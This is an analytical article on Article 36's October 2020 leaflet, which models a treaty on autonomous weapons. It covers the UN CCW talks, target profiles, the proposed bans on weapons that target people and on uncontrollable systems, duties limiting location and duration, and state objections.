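# Article 36's "Regulating autonomy in weapons systems" (October 2020): a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons

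## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the origin of the leaflet

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Some, such as naval mines and missile-defence guns, are already in service. Since 2014 governments have discussed at the United Nations whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. In October 2020 Article 36, a British non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons, published *Regulating autonomy in weapons systems*, a short illustrated leaflet that outlines a possible treaty. The treaty would cover all weapons that apply force based on sensor data, prohibit two kinds and place duties on the people who use the rest.

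### The convention and its group of experts

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which opened for signature in 1981 and now has 128 member states. The convention provides a general framework, and its protocols restrict particular weapons. One protocol covers incendiary weapons, and another, from 1995, banned blinding lasers before they came into use. New CCW rules on autonomous weapons would most likely be added as another protocol.

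Member states held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At their Fifth Review Conference, in December 2016, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has led the discussions since 2017. Every member state may take part, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and non-governmental organisations also attend. UN documents call the group's subject "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. In 2020 the states still had not agreed on a definition of the term, and some doubted that they needed one.

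The GGE, like the CCW, works and adopts its reports by consensus, so a single state can block a text. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) described how this allowed a handful of states, notably Russia and the United States, to hold up binding limits that many others wanted. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by majority. Anyone who proposed a treaty in Geneva therefore had to choose between wording that every military power could accept and a design for the states that were already willing, and Article 36 chose the latter.

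### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies whatever weapon a party to a conflict uses. Its main treaty rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must distinguish between military targets and civilians, and they may not attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. As precautions, they must also verify the target, choose weapons and methods with care, and cancel or suspend an attack when circumstances require it. Where no treaty covers a situation, the Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch (2021) relied on that clause in its case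 for a new treaty, since no existing treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

These duties fall on people. As Article 36 (2016) pointed out in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a machine that fires at a certain heat pattern is carrying out a process, not applying the rule of distinction. A commander has to anticipate the results of that process when judging whether an attack is lawful. The commander makes this judgement for each "attack", a term whose scope is somewhat flexible. One attack may include several strikes on several objects, but it needs some limits in space and time, or the judgement will no longer reflect actual events. Article 36 feared that weapons operating over wide areas and long periods would expand what counts as one attack, so that a commander would approve in a single decision what used to require many.

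The organisation takes its name from Article 36 of the same protocol, Additional Protocol I, which obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States carry out these reviews themselves, and the non-profit has no official part in them. The organisation did not think the reviews would be enough for autonomous weapons. It argued that if these weapons loosen the idea of an attack, they also weaken the tests that a reviewer applies to them.

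### Article 36 and "meaningful human control"

Article 36 was a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Richard Moyes, its managing partner in 2016, wrote three of its 2019 papers on autonomy in weapons. By its own account, the organisation coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which states then took up in the CCW and artificial intelligence researchers used in an open letter.

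The phrase rests on the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, has no real control. "Meaningful" marks the threshold that such a person fails to meet. Critics found the word vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until governments said what the control should consist of, and that it had offered the phrase to structure the debate rather than settle it. The reply is fair, but it leaves the harder task of defining that control unfinished. The 2016 paper named some elements of control, including predictable technology, accurate information about the place of use and timely human judgement, but did not specify how much of each would suffice.

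### The Guiding Principles of 2019

By late 2019 the GGE's main result was a list of principles. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, states agreed on ten in 2018 and added one in 2019. The CCW's members endorsed all eleven at their annual meeting in November 2019.

Several of the Guiding Principles restate existing law, including that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that states must review new ones. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. Under principle (c), which states added in 2019, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the use of the weapons complies with the law, and its quality and extent should depend on factors such as the operational context and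 the weapon's characteristics. Under other principles, states should address hacking and acquisition by terrorist groups, avoid treating machines as persons, and protect peaceful uses of the technology. In the last one, states affirm that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue.

Moyes went through the list paragraph by paragraph in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). He thought principle (c) useful, but "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". He thought the statement that IHL applies added nothing, because no state had denied it. He also objected that it named only IHL and so obscured human rights law, which governs the use of weapons outside the conduct of hostilities. He was more critical of a principle, promoted mainly by the United States, about using the new technologies to uphold compliance with the law. Moyes accepted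 that a new weapon might put civilians at less risk than an old one, but he argued that commanders can always comply with the law because they can call off the attack. He also criticized some fellow campaigners for saying that autonomous weapons could not apply the rule of proportionality, when the rule has only ever bound humans.

His larger objection was that the principles left out the political choices a rule needs. A rule has to specify which weapons it covers and which of those it forbids, and none of the eleven principles does either. He had made this objection in *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, in August 2019, while the GGE was still working on the principles. After the November meeting the organisation repeated the point in *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019), arguing that any consistent approach to regulation required choices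 that could not gain consensus under the CCW's rules as states interpreted them.

As Moyes acknowledged, the states had adopted the list as guidance for further work and "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". His criticism has more force against what France and Germany did with it. They presented the same eleven principles as a political declaration through a grouping called the Alliance for Multilateralism. Moyes wrote that this allowed them to argue that they had delivered the declaration they had earlier said they would work for.

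Article 36 did not expect the whole CCW to agree on anything better. For 2020, it wanted a sufficient group of states, international organisations and campaigners to use the same concepts and speak "the same policy language".

### Thirty papers and a partly remote session

Governments had given such a group few proposals to work from. In *Autonomy in weapons systems – considering approaches to regulation* (March 2020), Article 36 noted a "striking absence of detailed proposals". The GGE was due to meet for ten days in June and August, but the pandemic shut down meetings in Geneva. Most states were willing to meet online or in a mixed format. Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela were among those that objected, citing time differences and unequal technology, and Russia wanted to postpone everything until delegates could meet in person. To keep the work going, the chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia,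 invited states to explain in writing how they understood the Guiding Principles and would put them into practice.

The replies to the invitation had more substance than the meetings. Laura Bruun, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counted 23 commentaries and working papers. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 counted 30 from states. She included papers circulated by email, which may explain the difference. Kārkliņš used the replies to list points on which states agreed, including the need for further work on the type and extent of human control.

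The GGE finally met from 21 to 25 September 2020 under a new chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, with some delegates in Geneva and others online. Russia stayed away. States agreed that human control should guide any future framework but remained split over whether existing law was sufficient. Minor spoke by remote link on the last day. In her statement, which appears in Article 36's *Building towards a common solution* (2020), she told delegates that their own papers already contained parts of a treaty and urged states with common ground to develop it together even if the whole group would not. The five more days of talks planned for November never took place.

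Minor set out the evidence for that claim the following month. Minor (2020), in *'Autonomous' weapons*, sorted the contents of the 30 papers under the headings of Article 36's own model. The support was uneven:

- At least 14 commentaries mentioned limits on the time or area in which a weapon operates. This was the closest match with the duties that Article 36 proposed.
- At least 14 raised technical safeguards, such as a link to recall the weapon or a self-destruct mechanism. Minor thought these secondary: self-destruction may help to limit a weapon's running time, but it is not in itself a principle of control.
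- More than ten discussed whether users can predict or foresee what a weapon will do. Switzerland raised systems that might "evolve", and Sweden systems that "set their own goals".
- For a ban on targeting people she had less to go on. Cuba, Panama, Portugal and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. Spain, Sweden and others suggested limits on types of target, without necessarily specifying which types.

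Nine states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and Mexico, also acknowledged in a joint commentary that combining prohibitions with positive obligations (duties to act) could be valuable.

Minor cautioned that her references showed which papers touched on a theme, and that the states she cited did not necessarily support Article 36's proposals "in whole, in part (or in any way)". A government can favour time limits as good military practice and still oppose a treaty. The United States, according to her notes, wanted users to understand their weapons and discussed "false positives", but it was also among the leading opponents of new law. The counts are good evidence that states had begun to think about control in similar terms, but weak evidence that they supported the treaty. Minor was also reading the papers on behalf of the organisation that had designed the treaty.

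### The leaflet of October 2020

Article 36 announced the leaflet on 21 October 2020, less than four weeks after the September session closed. Its publication list includes the leaflet in English, Arabic, Dutch, Finnish, French, German, Hungarian, Norwegian, Portuguese and Spanish. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots later posted a copy on its website.

The leaflet has no named author. Minor and Moyes signed the announcement, *Key resource* (2020), which calls it "our new leaflet" and lists Minor as the contact for further translations. The leaflet opens with two questions: which systems are fundamentally unacceptable, and how people can keep control over the rest. Both also appear, in almost the same words, in the analysis that Minor signed alone. She probably helped with the wording, but the leaflet is properly credited to Article 36 as an organisation.

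The leaflet's ideas come from three 2019 papers, two by Moyes and one by Maya Brehm, also for Article 36. Moyes's *Target profiles* described the weapons by the sensor readings that cause them to apply force. His *Autonomy in weapons systems: mapping a structure for regulation* turned this into an outline of a legal instrument. It already contained a plainer version of the leaflet's central diagram, which shows one broad category with two prohibited areas and obligations for everything else. The case against targeting people comes from Brehm's *Targeting people*.

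Article 36's contribution in 2020 was mostly presentation. The leaflet has a few illustrated pages and a single footnote, and describes itself as a pamphlet that offers "a basic model". It sorts sample weapons, "real or imagined", into the parts of the diagram, and one of these weapons is the Terminator from the films. It has no articles, no formal definitions, and nothing on how states would join the treaty or verify that others were complying, so a diplomat could not have tabled it as a draft. It showed readers who had not followed six years of meetings what a treaty might contain.

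### The Sixth Review Conference

Russia refused to work under pandemic conditions, which held up the CCW until April 2021 (Hertwig 2022). The GGE then met in Geneva for 20 days between August and December, more than in any earlier year. The approaching Sixth Review Conference gave the group a deadline. Its new chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, wanted to send the conference agreed recommendations and a more ambitious mandate. Support grew for prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. By the last evening, 8 December, the states had agreed on only a few paragraphs. The substance went into a summary under the chair's own name, which carried less weight. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* reports that many delegations regarded Russia's opposition as a major obstacle.

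The Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021 and kept the GGE going. The UN's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) reproduces its decision, which instructed the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking existing CCW protocols into account as one example. The conference gave the group no mandate to negotiate a treaty and ten days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. Stop Killer Robots, in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails as a handful of states block the majority* (2021), counted 68 states that had by then called for a legal instrument. Sixteen states, most of them European, complained jointly that countries should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they were willing to consider a treaty process outside the CCW.

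## The model: one broad category, two prohibitions and a set of duties

Article 36 proposes a treaty that would cover one broad category of weapons. Within that category, it would ban weapons that identify people as targets and weapons that users cannot meaningfully control, and place duties on the users of all the others.

Each step takes only a few sentences. The fuller reasoning is in Moyes's and Brehm's 2019 papers and in a podcast series that Moyes and Minor recorded in March 2021.

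### The outer boundary

The treaty would cover every weapon that applies force based on processed sensor data, without a person setting the exact time and place of the strike. In *Target profiles*, Moyes described the process that all these weapons share, which he called the "sensor-analysis-force process". Sensors produce data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the result meets certain conditions. The process runs for some period and over some area, and during that time nobody checks the data before a strike.

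With guns, artillery shells and ordinary aircraft bombs, a commander judges that the target is at a particular place at a particular time and directs force there. The commander may be wrong, and a computer may do the aiming, but a person has chosen the point. Moyes described this as applying force to a "where and when". A naval mine applies force to a "what". The people who lay it choose a type of object, and it explodes when a ship with the right signature passes. Landmines, missile defences and some anti-tank munitions work the same way. Some missiles home in on a radar signal that an operator has selected. Moyes put these in a separate group because a person has already picked out the particular object. Article 36's November 2019 policy note excluded these missiles by covering only force applied "without human evaluation" of the sensor data.

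Armed forces value these weapons because they can hit a target whose position nobody knows, or react faster than a person could. But a commander who does not know where a strike will land cannot know exactly what will be there.

Several governments wanted to discuss only very advanced systems. Germany, for example, proposed a definition limited to weapons that operate "without reference to a set of pre-defined goals". Moyes thought this definition was a poor starting point for a treaty, but that the systems it described were good candidates for a prohibition within one. His category included the systems covered by every narrower definition proposed, so he could avoid the dispute about where "automatic" ends and "autonomous" begins. The category also covers systems with the sensor on one vehicle and the gun on another, because it describes a process rather than a piece of hardware.

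The category is broad enough to include many weapons that have been in service for decades. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, found automatic air defences in the arsenals of at least 89 countries. Moyes accepted that some of these weapons had caused little concern and that their users valued them. The model therefore could not ban the whole category, and it needed duties as well as prohibitions.

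### What a target profile catches

Any weapon in the category needs a target profile, the set of conditions under which it applies force. Moyes's simplest examples in *Target profiles* are landmines. In a typical anti-personnel mine, a weight of more than about 10 kg compresses a spring and sets off the explosive, so the profile is "more than 10 kg". For an anti-vehicle mine it might be "more than 150 kg". The designers intend one mine for people and the other for vehicles, but both mechanisms respond only to pressure.

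The anti-personnel mine, with its 10 kg threshold, will explode under everything that triggers the 150 kg anti-vehicle mine, and also under soldiers, farmers, many children and most livestock. The higher threshold excludes most people on foot, but not all. Moyes cited research at Loughborough University which found that a skipping child can exert more than 150 kg of downward force. His figures are only indicative. He put the threshold for anti-vehicle mines at perhaps 30 to 50 kg or more in *Target profiles and labels*, the second episode of the podcast (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), and at that level an adult could set one off just by walking.

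A profile is an approximation of what the user wants to hit. Some approximations are close; for example, few other objects will match the acoustic signature of an individual enemy warship. But a weapon with a very narrow profile may fail to strike a real tank that stands at an odd angle or in the shade of a tree. As Moyes pointed out in the podcast, anti-tank munitions are expensive, and a buyer does not want them to fall to the ground unused. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep profiles somewhat loose.

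States had already argued about profiles without using the term. In the negotiations on the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and in later CCW talks on other mines, they discussed anti-handling devices and sensitive fuzes, which can make an anti-vehicle mine explode under a person. Moyes took this as evidence that negotiators could write rules about what triggers a weapon.

Moyes's other main example is a weapon that strikes the heat of any vehicle engine, which a commander wants to use against enemy armoured vehicles. In a desert that contains only tanks, the vehicles that match the weapon's target profile are nearly the same as those the commander intends to hit. On a road with both military and civilian vehicles, both kinds match the profile. He gave no figures, but if the weapon strikes once in an area with five tanks and fifteen civilian lorries that match equally well, the chance of hitting a tank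 is one in four. Adding more lorries lowers the expected military gain and raises the expected civilian harm, although the weapon is the same.

The commander cannot weigh one against the other without knowing that lorries match the profile. Moyes considered it "wholly unsatisfactory" for a commander to plead ignorance of this afterwards. The people who test the weapon can contribute to that ignorance if they try it only on armoured vehicles and then report that it targets armoured vehicles. They leave out the fact the commander most needs to know, which is that lorries match the profile too.

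In the podcast, Moyes called a profile a "bundle of assumptions" about the outside world. For example, the assumption that a hot engine belongs to a tank holds in the desert but not on the road. Rules can therefore apply to the profile itself, or to where and when the weapon uses it. Minor called these control over "process" and control over "context", and the treaty would require both.

### The ban on targeting people

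The leaflet proposes prohibiting any weapon whose target profile represents people, whether or not its force is lethal. The main reason is moral: a machine that detects a heat shape or a way of moving matches a pattern and strikes the source without recognising a human being. In Moyes's view, this reduces people to data points, most crudely in the case of the anti-personnel mine, whose target profile contains only a person's weight. He applied the objection to soldiers as well as civilians, and would reject even a weapon that only ever hit enemy combatants.

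Brehm gave more reasons in *Targeting people*, her November 2019 note for Article 36, some of which concern error. Whether someone is a lawful target can change in a moment, as when a soldier surrenders. Detecting a firearm does not establish that a person is a lawful target, even together with clothing, gestures and location. She pointed to "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of unidentified men whose characteristics are associated with terrorism. Critics objected that these characteristics did not match the legal definitions and put men of military age at particular risk. People reviewed the data before those strikes, and an autonomous weapon would remove that check.

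Other reasons would apply even to a weapon that made no mistakes. The law permits attackers to spare an enemy they could lawfully kill. Brehm thinks that someone who fixes the decision in an algorithm beforehand gives up that discretion. It may also be impossible to explain to the victim's family or to a court why the machine classed this person as a target.

One way to avoid the problem of error is to keep civilians out of the area, as the law already requires around some minefields. Brehm replied that this shifts the burden of proof. The attacker is supposed to presume that people are civilians when in doubt, but anyone found inside such a zone would in effect have to show that they were not a target. Clearing the area also does not protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. In *Target profiles*, Moyes listed this kind of rule as an alternative to the ban but said it had "significant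 weaknesses". If states rejected the ban, he wanted them at least to forbid profiles based on age, race, gender or other social identities.

He did not argue that existing law already requires the ban. In Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), *Machines not targeting people*, the fourth episode of the podcast, he based it on moral and precautionary grounds, including the risk that biased data would lead weapons to single out particular groups. This was candid, but it meant that Article 36 had to persuade governments that were content with existing law. It could cite precedents. As Brehm noted, states had banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers because of what they do to people, and had treated anti-personnel mines more strictly than anti-vehicle mines. Article 36 could also argue that most states would give up little, because few weapons covered by the ban were in use apart from anti-personnel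 mines.

The ban covers only the profiling of people as targets, so many strikes that kill people fall outside it. If a missile matches the radar image of a tank and kills the crew, the ban does not apply, because the profile represented a vehicle. In the first episode of Article 36's podcast, Minor confirmed that the ban leaves out vehicles and buildings with people inside. It also leaves out software that picks out human targets for a person to review, "no matter how inadequate" the review might be. Other parts of the treaty, or other rules of war, would have to protect the tank crew. The ban's limit is easy to state, but strikes outside it also kill people, so the moral argument has to rest on how the weapon found them.

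The leaflet's example of a prohibited weapon is the Super aEgis II, a gun turret made by the South Korean company DODAAM. According to SIPRI, it can detect a human-sized target at up to 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night. Such sentry guns rely mainly on heat and movement and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. DODAAM designed this one to fire by itself, but added safeguards because prospective customers worried about mistakes. It now offers three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password and give the command to fire. In the second, the gun acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, it acts without supervision. DODAAM said all its users had chosen the mode with the password.

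Article 36 would prohibit the gun "in automatic mode". By its reasoning, the prohibition should cover the mode in which an operator can override the gun, because the gun would still fire at a person unless someone stopped it. In the password mode, the operator evaluates what the sensors have found, so the gun falls outside the treaty's category. The prohibition therefore applies only to a setting. Existing users could keep their guns, but they could also change the setting back.

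Brehm warned states not to stop at this ban. Weapons aimed at objects also kill people inside or near them, and many of the problems with control are the same whatever the target. By contrast, a German army paper of October 2019 had suggested that prohibiting certain lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough.

### The ban on weapons that nobody can control

Here the leaflet mentions systems that "set their own goals", systems whose conditions for applying force can change during use, and systems whose functioning nobody can explain. In each case the commander has to decide whether an attack is lawful without knowing what the weapon will treat as a target.

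The argument is clearest for profiles that change. If a commander approves an attack with a weapon that strikes one set of objects, and the weapon then revises its profile in flight, the approval no longer matches what the weapon will strike. Moyes also thought states could avoid further legal reviews of such weapons by approving the capacity to change at the outset and then maintaining that later profile changes did not change the weapon itself. He did not object to new profiles between uses, as long as someone had approved them for that system and the commander understood them.

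With machine learning, it is hard to know what the profile contains. Developers train a system on examples, and the features it uses to recognise a tank may not resemble anything a person would notice. In the podcast, Minor and colleagues discuss a system that is extremely reliable at identifying tanks as tanks. Tests can establish that reliability, but they cannot easily establish what else the system would identify as a tank, because the world contains far more kinds of object than any test. This is a better argument than the common complaint that machine learning is unreliable, because it applies even to a system that has done very well in tests.

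In Moyes's view, commanders need to know what will trigger the weapon in practice, including things they do not intend to hit, but they need not read computer code or memorise sensor values. He left open how complete that knowledge must be, a question that is crucial for a learned profile.

The leaflet's wording on machine-learned target profiles is stricter than that of the earlier policy note. In the note, Article 36 objected to machine-learned profiles "such that commanders do not know the actual characteristics" that will trigger force. The leaflet's list of prohibited "black box" systems includes those "where target profiles are constructed through 'machine learning'", with no such condition. If a developer could show, through thorough testing or better tools for interpreting the software, which objects would set the weapon off, the weapon could pass under the note but would still be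 prohibited under the leaflet's wording.

The condition probably dropped out when Article 36 shortened the text. The heading "black box" implies it, as does the leaflet's stated reason, that users could not sufficiently control the implications of such systems. In the 2021 podcast, Moyes again made the prohibition depend on whether users can understand the profile. The narrower reading is therefore better. But a diplomat who had only the leaflet could fairly conclude that Article 36 wanted to ban machine learning from target recognition altogether, which would be a much larger demand.

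### The duties on all other weapons

Even if a weapon strikes only objects and has a fixed target profile that its user understands, the user may not know where and when it will strike, or whether the object that matches the profile will be the intended one. Article 36 would therefore require users to control three things, which it summarized in a rhyme: "location, duration, target specification".

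The first two tie the commander's judgement of each attack to a particular situation. Moyes said in Article 36's podcast that existing munitions might scan a few hectares for a few seconds. A commander can find out what is in an area that small and expect little to change in that time. If the same munition searched a district for a day, vehicles would come and go, and the commander would have approved strikes in circumstances nobody had assessed.

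In *Target profiles*, Moyes proposed a further duty to keep the legal judgement close in time to the weapon's operation, because keeping the search short is not enough if it begins long after the decision. He drew on a 2019 ICRC statement that planning assumptions must remain valid until the attack takes place.

He also wanted commanders to control how many times a weapon may strike in one attack and to understand how powerful each strike is. The leaflet covers these only by referring to "other aspects of design and use", but the number of strikes greatly affects the risk of error. If each strike had a 2% chance of hitting the wrong object, and the errors were independent, a weapon that struck twenty times would have about a one in three chance of hitting the wrong object at least once.

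Moyes proposed no maximum area, time or number of strikes because he thought any figure would be somewhat arbitrary for a category that runs from landmines to missile defences. Instead, users would have to set limits that allow a commander to meet existing legal obligations. This makes the duties adaptable to future weapons but leaves much to the judgement of the armed forces that apply them.

Some participants in the talks had suggested that a weapon could itself protect civilians, for example by holding its fire when it detects an ambulance. Moyes doubted this, because many vehicles serve as ambulances and their markings are not always visible. The law also presumes that an object is civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, whereas such a weapon would spare only what it could recognise. He could accept a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross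 its line of fire, because the setting is simple and the crew stays in charge. But in general he wanted a rule that commanders must not count on the machine to avoid civilians when they assess an attack.

The leaflet places two existing weapons under these duties. One is Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the missile has a mode in which it searches a set area and uses high-resolution radar images to strike vehicles inside a designated "kill box". SIPRI reports that the version it examined attacks only armoured vehicles and can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings. Before launch, the operator has to assess whether there are civilians or friendly forces in the area, so crews already do much of what Article 36 asks for. However, on the leaflet's literal wording, Brimstone would be prohibited if it used a machine-learned target profile,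 even if that profile made fewer mistakes.

Phalanx, the other example, is a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. It fires at an object that is approaching, on course to hit the ship and travelling within a set range of speeds. SIPRI assumes that guns of this type normally fire without approval for each engagement, while an operator supervises and can stop them. Article 36 said that the duties it proposed would promote practices that "certain militaries" already follow with such systems, which usually operate for short periods in a known location.

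These practices do not rule out disaster. Minor acknowledged in the podcast that missile defences have struck civilian aircraft that matched their target profiles. The profile is not always at fault. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to SIPRI, the ship's combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress, mistook it for an attacking warplane. Limits on location, duration and targets would not have prevented that mistake. Moyes described these three controls as necessary conditions for lawful use, and said an attack could meet all three and still be illegal.

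## Where governments and lawyers disagreed with the model

Article 36 designed the duties in its model to help commanders comply with existing rules. Several governments replied that those rules were enough. Others did not want a treaty to affect weapons they already owned. Scholars disagreed about whether a machine may ever aim at a person, and about how far anyone can rely on a target profile that software has learned from examples.

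Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, gave two reasons why states struggle to agree on regulation in the CCW. They need new diplomatic language, and they are reluctant to give up the military value of autonomy while arms control in general is in decline. He still considered a binding rule feasible, and necessary because the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. If he is right about the military value, a government may reject the treaty even when it has no good legal argument against it.

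### Is existing law enough?

According to the chair's summary (United Nations, 2019), some delegations told the GGE in 2019 that IHL could deal with any challenge from these weapons, and many stressed the value of national weapons reviews. The United States' working paper *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) made the most detailed argument. It called IHL "a comprehensive framework" and applied it to several uses of autonomy.

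The Americans saw no new legal issue in some of these uses, because the operator chooses the target and the sensors only improve the aim. For example, an operator may fire a missile at a particular air-defence battery, which the missile then finds by comparing the battery's radar emissions with a stored library. The law is harder to apply when a commander activates a weapon without knowing what it will strike, such as a gun that shoots down incoming rockets or a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. In the American reading, this commander respects the rule of distinction by intending to attack only military targets and using a weapon that reliably attacks only those. To apply the rule of proportionality, the commander estimates the risk to civilians beforehand. Precautions might include warnings to air traffic, monitoring, and rounds that self-destruct in flight.

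The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) proposed that the GGE adopt this reading as its own conclusions. Commanders would consider which civilians are present "within the area and during the time" that the weapon operates. Article 36 also wanted commanders to consider area and time, but it would require them to limit both, whereas the United States treated them as facts to weigh.

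India and Russia also considered existing law sufficient, according to *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC). China took no clear position. At least 20 states and the Non-Aligned Movement asked for new law. Minor noted that Israel shared the American view of weapons as tools for carrying out a person's intent. The British government that left office in July 2024 had gone further and described a treaty as "a threat to UK defence interests", according to *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons* (Minor, 2024).

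Moyes asked the states that called existing law sufficient what it required in specific cases, rather than trying to prove that it had a gap. Article 36 published the questions for use in national capitals. He asked whether it is acceptable for a weapon to identify people as targets by their biometrics, whether its target profile may change after activation without a person certifying the change, and whether a weapon that strikes certain civilian objects as well as military ones should be kept out of places where the two are mixed. He doubted that these states would give the same answers. *From "pink eyed terminators" to a clear-eyed response* (Moyes, 2020) argued that Britain's statements already contained useful detail on human control, and that the country's claim to need no new rules obscured this.

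He also thought that weapons reviews could not fill the gap. Reviewers measure a weapon against existing obligations, and no explicit obligation covers, for example, a weapon that develops its own target profiles. Another weakness in the American position is that the United States does not accept that it is bound by the rule on reviews in Additional Protocol I. It is not a party to the protocol, and its 2020 commentary denies that the rule is customary law. It reviews its weapons anyway and calls this good practice.

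Recent legal work on target verification supports Moyes's doubts. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. A 2021 SIPRI report by Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac left open how long before a strike attackers may make the assessments the law requires, how long these stay valid after the weapon is activated, and whether anyone must keep them up to date. The ICRC reads the duty as requiring the user to complete verification before launch. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this cannot work when the user has chosen only a category of target and the weapon has to find the individual targets within it.

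Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a target, and singling out the individual object. Nobody can complete the last part until the weapon has found something, so the duty to verify continues after activation. This also affects the proportionality assessment, which presupposes a verified military target. In the American example of the mountain pass, the commander has complied once the mines are in place and the risks assessed. On Sari's reading, part of the duty remains when a tank drives up, and no person is there to perform it. He therefore examines which parts fall to the operator and which to the machine, which calls into question the ICRC's position that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

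A post on the Cambridge Blog traces such disputes to a more basic disagreement. Lawyers can treat an autonomous weapon like any other and ask whether the armed forces can meet their obligations while using it, or they can ask whether the system itself meets the obligations a soldier would otherwise have had. Moyes and the United States both hold that the law binds people, not machines, so they differ less on theory than their conclusions suggest.

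Although Sari's reading binds no government, it is hard to argue that the law is already clear if the ICRC, the United States and a specialist in the field understand such a basic duty differently. The ICRC warned in 2021 that such differences could lead some states to develop weapons that others considered illegal. Governments have also proposed remedies other than a treaty. Portugal proposed a non-binding compendium of the existing rules in 2021, which the Philippines called a "distraction", and the United States and several allies later submitted draft articles based on IHL. If governments answered Moyes's questions publicly and their answers matched, the case for new duties would be much weaker. The ban on targeting people would still need a treaty, because Moyes never claimed that existing law contains one.

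IHL also does not cover one danger raised in the leaflet, that of arms races and crises that escalate through high-speed systems. It governs how soldiers conduct attacks, so two navies could both obey it while their automatic weapons triggered each other. Article 36's model has no specific rule against this either. It does not limit the number of weapons or how fast they react, and relies on clear prohibitions to influence even states that do not join at first.

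The opponents have not changed their view much. In a 2024 submission, the United States repeated that IHL already provides the applicable prohibitions and regulations. As the GGE was finishing its report for the 2026 Review Conference, Türkiye said that the text's references to control and human judgement set no legal standards beyond existing IHL, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye added that the group's work should not become the basis for a treaty.

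### How wide should the category be?

France and Germany told the CCW in 2018 that the talks should cover only fully autonomous weapons, "which do not exist to date". Supporters of a narrow scope argued that existing "automatic" systems are more predictable. A narrow scope also has a practical advantage, because states find it easier to give up weapons they do not have. This is partly why the CCW's ban on blinding lasers succeeded. Moyes suspected that some governments were mainly worried about restrictions on weapons they already owned. Switzerland objected that a technically simple weapon can still be highly autonomous in how it selects and attacks targets, as a mine is.

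The wide category is also an unusual subject for a treaty, because it describes a process. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) gives the example of an armed drone, which is outside the category when an operator directs it against a specific target but inside it when a separate computer and sensor system directs it. A government therefore cannot simply list the hardware the treaty would affect, and an inspector could not identify a covered weapon by looking at it.

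Governments worried most about how the treaty would affect missile defence. Article 36 replied that the treaty would cover Iron Dome, Aegis and similar systems, but that neither of its prohibitions would apply to them, because their users can understand what triggers them and control where and for how long they operate, and because they target projectiles. It advised states to "move on" from this worry.

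The reply is convincing on the prohibitions, but the duties are less straightforward. A ship's crew can switch on its guns when it expects an attack, but a battery that protects a city has to operate for as long as rockets may come. A limit on duration would do little in that case, and the safety of passing airliners would depend on a narrow target profile, supervision and warnings to air traffic.

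The model gave governments more reason to worry about the mines they already owned than about their missile defences. An anti-vehicle mine would be legal under the model, but it can remain active long after the commander's assessment of the area is out of date. Read strictly, the duty to control duration would require armies to fit mines with timers or remove them in time. The United States treats self-deactivation as one of several precautions to consider. Anti-personnel mines would fall under the ban on targeting people, so a state that had stayed out of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty would have to give them up if it joined this one. Moyes pointed out that mines already have their own treaties, but the leaflet leaves open how the new rules would fit with those treaties.

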